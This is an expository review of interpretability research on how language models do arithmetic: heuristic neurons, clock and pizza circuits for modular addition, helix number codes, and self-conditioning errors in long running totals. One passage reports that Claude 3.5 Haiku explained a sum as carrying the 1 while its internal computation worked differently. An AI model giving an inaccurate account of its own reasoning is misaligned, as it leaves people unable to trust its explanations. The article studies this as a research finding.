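| Pattern | The digits fit a template | Addition: results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | Subtraction: raises the answer 0 |
| Multi-result | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | Division: results 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

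A program then assigned neurons to rules. For a rule that applies to k problems in the grid, it took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and assigned the neuron to the rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of them. For rules about results, it also took into account how strongly the neuron raised the score of the correct answer. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one.

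These labels are loose, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest responses can fall outside the rule it matches. The researchers also chose the threshold and the list of rules by hand, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a network this way.

### Adding up the votes

Each neuron raises or lowers the scores of many possible answers at once. The model adds up these contributions, or votes, and turns the total scores into probabilities. The table works through 226 − 68 = 158 with invented votes and only four candidates:

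| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tens digit of result is 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result from 160 to 190 (fires weakly, in error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** | **7** | **6** |

The candidate 158 has the highest total score, although no single rule picks it out. A candidate's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the candidates, which gives 158 a probability of 66% and 168 one of 24%. If the rule for the tens digit fails to fire, the score of 158 drops to 5 while 168 stays at 6, and the model answers 168 with a probability of 68%.

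In this example, a rule covers the problem but does not activate. A model could also fail because it has too few rules for a problem. Nikankin and colleagues tested that possibility on 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on those problems. This only partly explains the errors, because the outcome also depends on the contributions to other answers.

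### Switching rules off

If the model depends on these rules, disabling one should mainly hurt the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues set every neuron of one heuristic to zero and retested problems that the model had solved, then repeated this for each heuristic. Accuracy had averaged about 95% beforehand. Afterwards it was:

| Operation | Problems the disabled rule covers | Other problems |
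|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

The prediction held best for addition, and the gap for multiplication was only nine points. The researchers give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further: some neurons don't fire on every problem their rule covers, and other rules also help solve each problem.

In a second test, the researchers used each problem's numbers and answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then disabled neurons belonging to those heuristics. This impaired performance far more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. The result held in all four models and is the best evidence that the heuristic labels correspond to something the models use.

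The evidence that the rules do the calculating is weaker. A neuron for "tens digit of result is 5" can fire on 226 − 68 only if the network has already accounted for the borrow from the tens. The label describes which problems activate the neuron, but not how the network found the digit. Rules about ranges are less puzzling, because the rough sizes of two numbers are enough to estimate their difference.

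*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026), a replication, applied the same classification to three Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights. In the largest model, 79% of the labels for addition referred to the result rather than to the numbers being added. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the model's activity. It was right more than half the time from layer 19 onward and reached 92% by layer 29. Many late neurons may therefore strengthen an answer that earlier layers have largely worked out.

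### The same neurons in code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model uses the same neurons when a calculation is written in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem. A model's accuracy can vary a lot between these formats. The eight-billion-weight model got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

The researchers identified the most important neurons for each format separately and kept those common to all three. Disabling these shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect. They then took problems that the model solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. When they selected the shared neurons from the top 50 per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions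 and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

This confirms that a small set of neurons matters across formats, which would be surprising if the model had memorized each format's problems separately. But the successful run already contains the correct answer in its late layers, so copying activity from it may just transfer that answer. The neurons' family labels also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same families in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%.

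### When the rules appear in training

Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from different points in training, which let Nikankin and colleagues trace the heuristics from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics developed gradually. At each earlier point, the neurons that would still be part of the heuristics at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer cut accuracy to near zero at every point, even on problems the model had been solving.

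Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is unlikely. That is reasonable for Pythia-6.9B, but the fully trained model still answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, so its training history can't show how a more accurate model learned addition. A late change to a general method, like the one in the network that learned modular addition, might occur only in models that become better at arithmetic.

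### What removing memorized text does to arithmetic

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined memorization in general. The researchers looked for the weights that the seven-billion-weight model OLMo-2 uses to recite passages from its training text, removed them, and measured which other abilities got worse.

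Merullo and colleagues' method uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss rises steeply when the weights change in some directions, and this steepness is called curvature. The loss on a single memorized passage is very sensitive to certain directions, but these differ between passages, so most of them have little curvature when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts use remain curved. The researchers split the weight matrices into components and used about 20 million tokens of text to estimate each component's average curvature as λ × μ, where μ reflects how strongly typical text drives the component's input and λ how strongly the loss reacts to its output. In three late layers, they then kept the most curved components, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

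Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
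| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original until the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

The edit may have deleted stored sums, or it may have damaged narrow machinery that calculates precisely. Merullo and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. They consider the first possible at the model's size, and one of their tests used only two-digit addition and subtraction, whose answers would fit easily in a table. They also note that rarely used weights could hold sophisticated structure, such as the helix-shaped code for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

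The method can't distinguish the two, because it ranks components by how much they matter to typical text. Even a perfect column adder would look flat if few of the 20 million tokens needed it. The results for facts are consistent with this. The edit barely affected the most common types of fact, but accuracy on who runs which company, one of the rarest types, fell by 78%. The same study also has evidence against a close link between arithmetic and recitation. Another editing method cut recitation of the training passages to 6% but lowered accuracy on the word problems by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8 for Goodfire's edit.

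The pattern of errors after the edit would be more informative. If the edit removed table entries, the model should get some sums wrong but still solve others with similar digits. If it damaged a shared mechanism, all sums that need the same step, such as a carry from the tens, should be affected. Researchers could also recompute the curvature on text full of arithmetic to see whether the damaged components are still flat when the model uses them often.

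### Could the bag itself be an algorithm?

The main objection to the heuristics view is that enough narrow rules might amount to an algorithm. The column method of addition itself relies on 200 narrow cases, none of which is enough to add two long numbers. If a model had a rule for every pair of digits in every position, and combined those rules correctly with the carries, it would be adding.

Each heuristic only approximates the correct rule, but a combination of heuristics could implement it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also cautions that explaining a model's answers through heuristics doesn't identify a unique mechanism behind them.

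Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) offer evidence for the objection in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for separate groups of neurons handling the units, tens and hundreds, and tested them by swapping activity between problems. In one example, the model solves 347 + 231 = 578 with the units group's activity replaced by its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, only the last digit should change, giving 573. In Llama3-8B, swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

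Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of these digit circuits. A rule for "results from 900 to 999" is the same as "hundreds digit is 9", and they found a neuron with this rule in the hundreds group and one for even results in the units group. But this was a small exploratory check, and the digit groups are much less selective than the 1% of neurons in the earlier study, since they include on average 60% of the neurons in each layer examined.

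When the researchers swapped in units activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the answer mostly shifted toward 572 rather than 582. The last digit changed, but the tens did not receive the carry. Baeumel and colleagues infer that the model handles carries somewhere else. Independent digit groups can't add in general without a way to handle carries. For this reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether any of the addition circuits found so far are really how models add. It also notes that earlier work detected carry information in a model without showing that the model uses it.

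### Longer numbers

Defenders of the heuristics view can reply that a set of narrow rules would not extend to longer numbers. A neuron that responds to results from 240 to 270 does not help with a result of 24,000, and the model would need new rules for each added digit to answer in a single forward pass. Llama3-8B also makes errors on short problems, which suggests that its rules are unreliable even there.

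The reply is less convincing when a model writes its answer one digit at a time, because it can then use the same rules again in every column. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leading digit first, so at each column it has to anticipate the carry from the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues define a carry potential:

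Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the leading digit of the answer.

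The model's internal activity varied smoothly with Φ instead of jumping from one carry value to the next, and its errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with random noise and then rounds it down to get the carry. If Φ is 0.98, a small overestimate can produce a carry of 1 instead of 0, which makes the digit one too high.

This method still relies partly on an estimate of size, like the range heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, but it applies the estimate at any column of a long number. When adding two numbers, the next column to the right settles the carry unless its digits sum to exactly 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. A crude rule that uses only the next two columns would therefore have to guess only when both sum to 9, about 1% of the time. If half of its guesses were right, it would still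 solve about nine in ten random 20-digit sums. It would have no reliable way to solve 44,445 + 55,555, where a carry from the units has to pass through four columns that each sum to 9. High accuracy on random long sums is therefore compatible with a heuristic, and sums with many consecutive columns that add to 9 are a better test.

Large models make mistakes near such thresholds. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested got worse at adding two numbers as the numbers grew longer. Many errors were wrong carries in borderline columns, where the digits sum to 9 or 10. Others came from misalignment, in which the model shifts one number sideways before adding. These two kinds of error together made up 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rough estimate of the carry would explain the borderline errors, but so would occasional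 mistakes in applying a correct carrying procedure. Misalignment fits the heuristics view less well, since a model that has shifted a number by one place may still add the columns correctly.

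## The case that training produces real algorithms

Very small networks offer the clearest evidence that training can produce an algorithm, because researchers can work out what nearly every part of them does. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. Sums wrap around after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

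The task has 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had only memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%. Dziri and colleagues looked for this delayed improvement, called grokking, in GPT-3 and did not find it.

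### Addition as rotation

The network's final method adds numbers like hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Each hour takes up 30° of the clock face, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock, so the sum wraps around without a separate step.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, two standard identities give the coordinates of the sum:

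cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

On the clock, 10 has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, while 3 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, the coordinates of 30°. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

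The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all the others.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart. For 55 + 71, the correct answer 13 would score 1 and its neighbour 14 would score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this sum to explain why the network needs more than one circle. On a faster circle, each number is k steps of 3.2° from the one before, an angle of w = 2πk/113 radians. Neighbours are then further apart, but some distant numbers land close together. With k = 14, the score for 14 drops to 0.71, but 21 scores almost 1.

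Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five values of k and added up the scores. For 55 + 71, this gives:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

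The totals weight the five circles equally, though the real network does so only roughly. With equal weights, no wrong answer scores higher than 29, so the network can tolerate a lot of noise.

### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas that each used sines and cosines of a single frequency (one value of k), and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, apparently because the rest was noise. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability.

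Later work supports the view that training produces real algorithms. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained small models on modular arithmetic written in several artificial languages. Five wave components of the neurons' activity were enough to preserve each model's solution, and the models needed them to perform well.

### From memorizing to calculating

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track how the method formed. Throughout training, they measured the loss with only these frequencies kept, to see how well rotation worked by itself, and with only these frequencies removed, to see how far the network still relied on memorized answers.

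For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to the training problems came to depend more and more on rotation, but its loss on unseen problems barely moved. From 9,400 to 14,000, it discarded the memorized answers, and only then began to solve unseen problems. Accuracy jumped suddenly, but the method behind it had been developing for thousands of passes. A network that scores poorly on new problems may therefore still contain part of an algorithm, masked by memorized answers.

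Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, probably caused the switch from memorization to rotation. Rotation gives the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. Lack of space did not force the switch, because the network's layer sizes imply roughly 227,000 weights, and at 3.6 bits per weight, the complete table of 12,769 answers would fit in about a tenth of them.

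*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete and training favors the more efficient one. They correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when trained further on too few examples. Grokking is therefore reversible. Whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on the data and on the pressure to keep weights small, and both are very different in a language model trained on a huge body of text.

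### The same answers from a different method

Networks can also solve modular addition in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One, a standard one-layer transformer, used the rotation method, which they call the Clock. The other had fixed attention, so it could not adjust how much weight it gave each number, and it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

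The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies at 15° clockwise from 12, as does the point halfway between 12 and 1. The point halfway between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. All pairs that sum to 1 on the clock have their midpoints on this same line through the centre. The network therefore only needs to determine which line a midpoint is on, and the lines divide the clock face into slices.

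Using the midpoint to add two numbers fails when they are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the sums are 12 and 2. The score of the correct answer contains the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite positions. In the Clock method, the score doesn't depend on the difference between the numbers.

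Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. When they kept only one of this network's circles, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%, because each circle covers pairs that the others get wrong. The standard network had perfect accuracy with three circles.

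Both methods use circles in a network's internal codes, so finding circles is not enough to identify the method. But whether the methods are different algorithms is debatable. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainders of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on one circle, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers and many different moduli.

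Clock and Pizza would then be like the books in Levesque's room, which use tables of different sizes but all count as addition. This comparison seems right for deciding whether a network has an algorithm at all. The difference between the two methods still matters for predicting errors, since only Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models that had learned from general text and were not trained specifically to add. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

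Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers internally using a straight line, with numbers ordered by size, and several circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. Their generalized helix represents a number a by nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Counting up by T goes once around the circle with period T, so a number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit.

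To add 36 and 59, the model would rotate each circle as in the Clock method:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 or 195 |

The line then separates 95 from 195. In principle, it could give the answer alone, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding with just the straight-line part of GPT-J's codes and got under 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

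The researchers tested whether the models use the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing its internal activity for that number with the helix code of the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.2 points. Copying in the model's real activity for the right number raised it by 8.3, and a polynomial code with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect. Removing the helix from the model's activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that position.

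They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing these neurons' real inputs with values calculated from the helix preserved roughly 75% of their performance.

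That leaves a quarter of this performance unexplained, and the most important step is still missing: how the model combines two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons do this with the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate the computation. The helix for a + b also had weaker effects in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which may use other methods as well. In GPT-J the codes change abruptly at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers doesn't simply continue to larger ones. The helix also accounts for multiplication less well than for addition.

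The helix explains GPT-J's errors better than a failure to carry does. Of the model's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the circle with period 100 and the line can separate them. Answers that were 10 too low were not more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is when a dropped carry would produce them.

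Wave patterns in a model's number codes would be weak evidence without these interventions. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. But a simple classifier predicted a number's last digit well from the transformer's codes and no better than chance from the LSTM's. People write round numbers more often than others, and a network can pick up that regularity without being able to add.

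### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), by the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku solves 36 + 59 without written steps. The model follows parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out the last digit exactly, finding that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

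To find these paths, the researchers approximated the model's layers with a larger set of units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They then suppressed individual features in the real model. Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which changed the last digit but not the rough size. However, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself.

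The feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9 also works outside plain sums. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A small table of last digits that the model can use in many places would explain this, but a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not.

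When asked how it got 95, Claude described adding the digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and separately learned to calculate. Its explanation is therefore not evidence that the network carries the 1 when it adds.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The result is also hard to assign to one side of the debate, because an exact table of last digits is part of the column method, but an estimate of the sum's size is a heuristic.

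### One set of neurons, two descriptions

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in one camp, and Nikankin and colleagues, in the other, both studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama. But Kantamneni and Tegmark used smaller numbers and added a short instruction to each problem, which may be why GPT-J and Pythia did so much better in their study. The models could therefore have used different methods in the two studies.

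The heuristics account covers all four operations but doesn't explain how the network computes the properties of the result that its neurons respond to. The helix account partly explains this for addition. If the model has already built a helix for a + b, a neuron can read the result's last digit or rough size from it.

Many of the heuristics are also what we would see if we looked at a helix one neuron at a time. A neuron that follows a wave with a period of 2 responds to even results or to odd ones, which makes it a modulo rule. If another neuron follows a wave with a period of 100, peaks at 95 and counts as active above 90% of its peak, it will respond to results from 88 to 102, which looks like a range rule. So the two accounts could well describe the same neurons at two levels, with the narrow rules describing individual neurons and the rotation describing what they do together.

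The match is incomplete. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' division neurons respond to results such as 1, 2, 7 or 8, which do not form an obvious wave. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave patterns as only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that the Llama neurons in the heuristics study look different from those they found in GPT-J.

How the rules fit together is still disputed. They may be unrelated heuristics, in which case there is no reason to expect their boundaries to line up. If they instead carry out a rotation, neurons with the same period should work on the same circle, and their combined output should point to the correct sum.

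*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8 to get 14 in base ten, and later layers turned 14 into February. It did this even though its codes for the months form a circle, which it could have used to count six steps from August. When the researchers copied the activity for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into other questions about months, the model tended to answer February. When the model had named the wrong month, its activity still contained the correct sum in 63% of tests.

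Most of the addition in one middle layer came from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fell into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron's output acted like an arrow on a circle, and the arrows added up to one that pointed to the sum's position.

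Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. For questions about hours, one neuron multiplies two signals. The first responds to starting times that are multiples of five, and the second to numbers of added hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Another neuron fires when an even number is paired with an odd one. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the two neurons with a period of 2, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity.

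This is the best evidence so far that narrow rules in a language model can form an organized procedure, and it explains part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. But it comes from one model, and mainly from one layer. Keeping only the 28 neurons hurt accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues probably missed some neurons with long periods. They also had to amplify the wave patterns tenfold to steer the model's answers, which suggests that later layers rely on other information too.

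### Three conditions for an algorithm

Finding a mechanism inside a network is not the same as finding an algorithm. The mechanism must cover all inputs of the relevant kind, including awkward ones. It must cause the answer, so that changing it changes the output in the predicted way. And it must extend to inputs that the network did not see in training. The cases differ in how well they meet these conditions:

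| Case | Covers all inputs | Causes the answer | Extends to new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock network, modulo 113 | Yes, nearly all 12,769 problems | Yes | Yes, to the 70% of problems left out of training |
| Pizza network, modulo 59 | Only by combining circles, since each fails on opposite numbers | Yes | The formula applies to any pair, with the same gaps |
| Helix in GPT-J | 80.5% of two-digit sums | Mostly, but one step is unexplained | Not shown |
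| 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | Most sums of numbers up to 100, less reliably for large ones | Yes, within one layer | To months, weekdays and hours, but not to larger numbers |
| Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not established | Partly, with some unexpected results | To other contexts, such as journal dates |

Nanda and colleagues' network meets all three, which shows that ordinary training can produce an algorithm that nobody programmed in. However, the network cannot take numbers above 112, so "all inputs" means a finite table that it was large enough to store. We know that it calculates because it solved problems it had never seen and because the interventions worked, but neither fact shows that a network can learn to add numbers of any length.

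For language models, the third condition is the hardest to check. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and found that it still worked for the other 20%. This shows that the codes follow a regular pattern, but GPT-J's training text may have included every two-digit sum many times. Reuse of the same mechanism for months or journal dates is better evidence, since it rules out a separate stored answer for each kind of question. *Assign and Add* (2026) similarly found that a much smaller model used a single circuit for modular addition with both plain numbers and variables that stood for numbers. But a model that used one small table of sums in many contexts would also pass this kind of test.

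A stricter test is possible with existing models. The research group EleutherAI trained both GPT-J and Pythia on the Pile, a published collection of text. Researchers could look for three-digit sums that never occur in the Pile and check whether the same neurons produce the right answers for them.

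## The case that models know the procedure but make slips carrying it out

GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and much larger models lose carries in long additions. Models could make these errors even if they have learned an algorithm for arithmetic. People who know long multiplication also get products wrong, usually because they miscopy a digit or forget a carry. If models err in the same way, a wrong answer to a long problem shows only that the model made a mistake in one of many steps.

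### Knowing a rule and applying it

Linguistics has an older version of this idea. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Limited memory and lapses of attention can disrupt performance. English grammar allows "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", but most people lose track of which noun goes with which verb. They can work out with pencil and paper that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died, which suggests that they knew the rule but ran out of memory.

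The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if it leads to predictions, because otherwise one can blame any failure on performance and still claim competence. A model that knows a procedure but makes slips should do single steps almost perfectly. It should get a given step right on most repeated attempts, because accidental errors don't keep recurring at the same step. It should also get further through the procedure when something else keeps track of the intermediate results, as paper does for someone reading a difficult sentence.

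In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). These terms match Chomsky's only loosely, since competence covers both finding a plan and understanding its steps, while a researcher can give a model a plan that it would never have found. Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. To test whether execution is hard by itself, they designed a task that requires no planning.

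### Keeping a running total

The model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the user names one or more of the words, and the model adds their values to a running total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first total is 57. The user then names "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), and the total becomes −39. The dictionary stays in the prompt and the user chooses the words, so the model doesn't have to recall facts from its training or plan which values to add.

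In the main experiment, the user named one word per turn and the models answered without writing out intermediate steps. Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, more than half of its runs would have remained free of mistakes for almost 70 turns.

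Larger models stayed accurate for more steps than smaller models that were equally accurate on the first step. The rule "add this word's value to the total" is too simple for a larger model to learn much better, so the extra weights probably helped the models apply it more reliably.

Models were also tested on each part of the task separately. They were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of unrelated numbers, even over many turns. When they had to add a given number to their own running total, accuracy slowly declined, and faster when they also had to look up the number. Models therefore struggle mainly with keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

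This is good evidence that execution can fail even when a model has both the plan and the knowledge. It does not establish that execution errors explain the failures in long multiplication or the Tower of Hanoi, where a model may also lack the plan. The procedure here is also very small, consisting of a single rule with each new input supplied from outside.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, and found that accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. If slips were independent accidents, a model would be as likely to make one on turn 1 as on turn 100.

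Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models did worse than on the first turn, so length matters. Adding errors to the history made them worse still, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

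Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, complicates the comparison with a careless person. Someone who knows how to add can add 46 to a wrong total as easily as to a right one. But a language model has also learned to continue text the way it began, so a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them. The model may have learned the rule, but this tendency to imitate can interfere with applying it.

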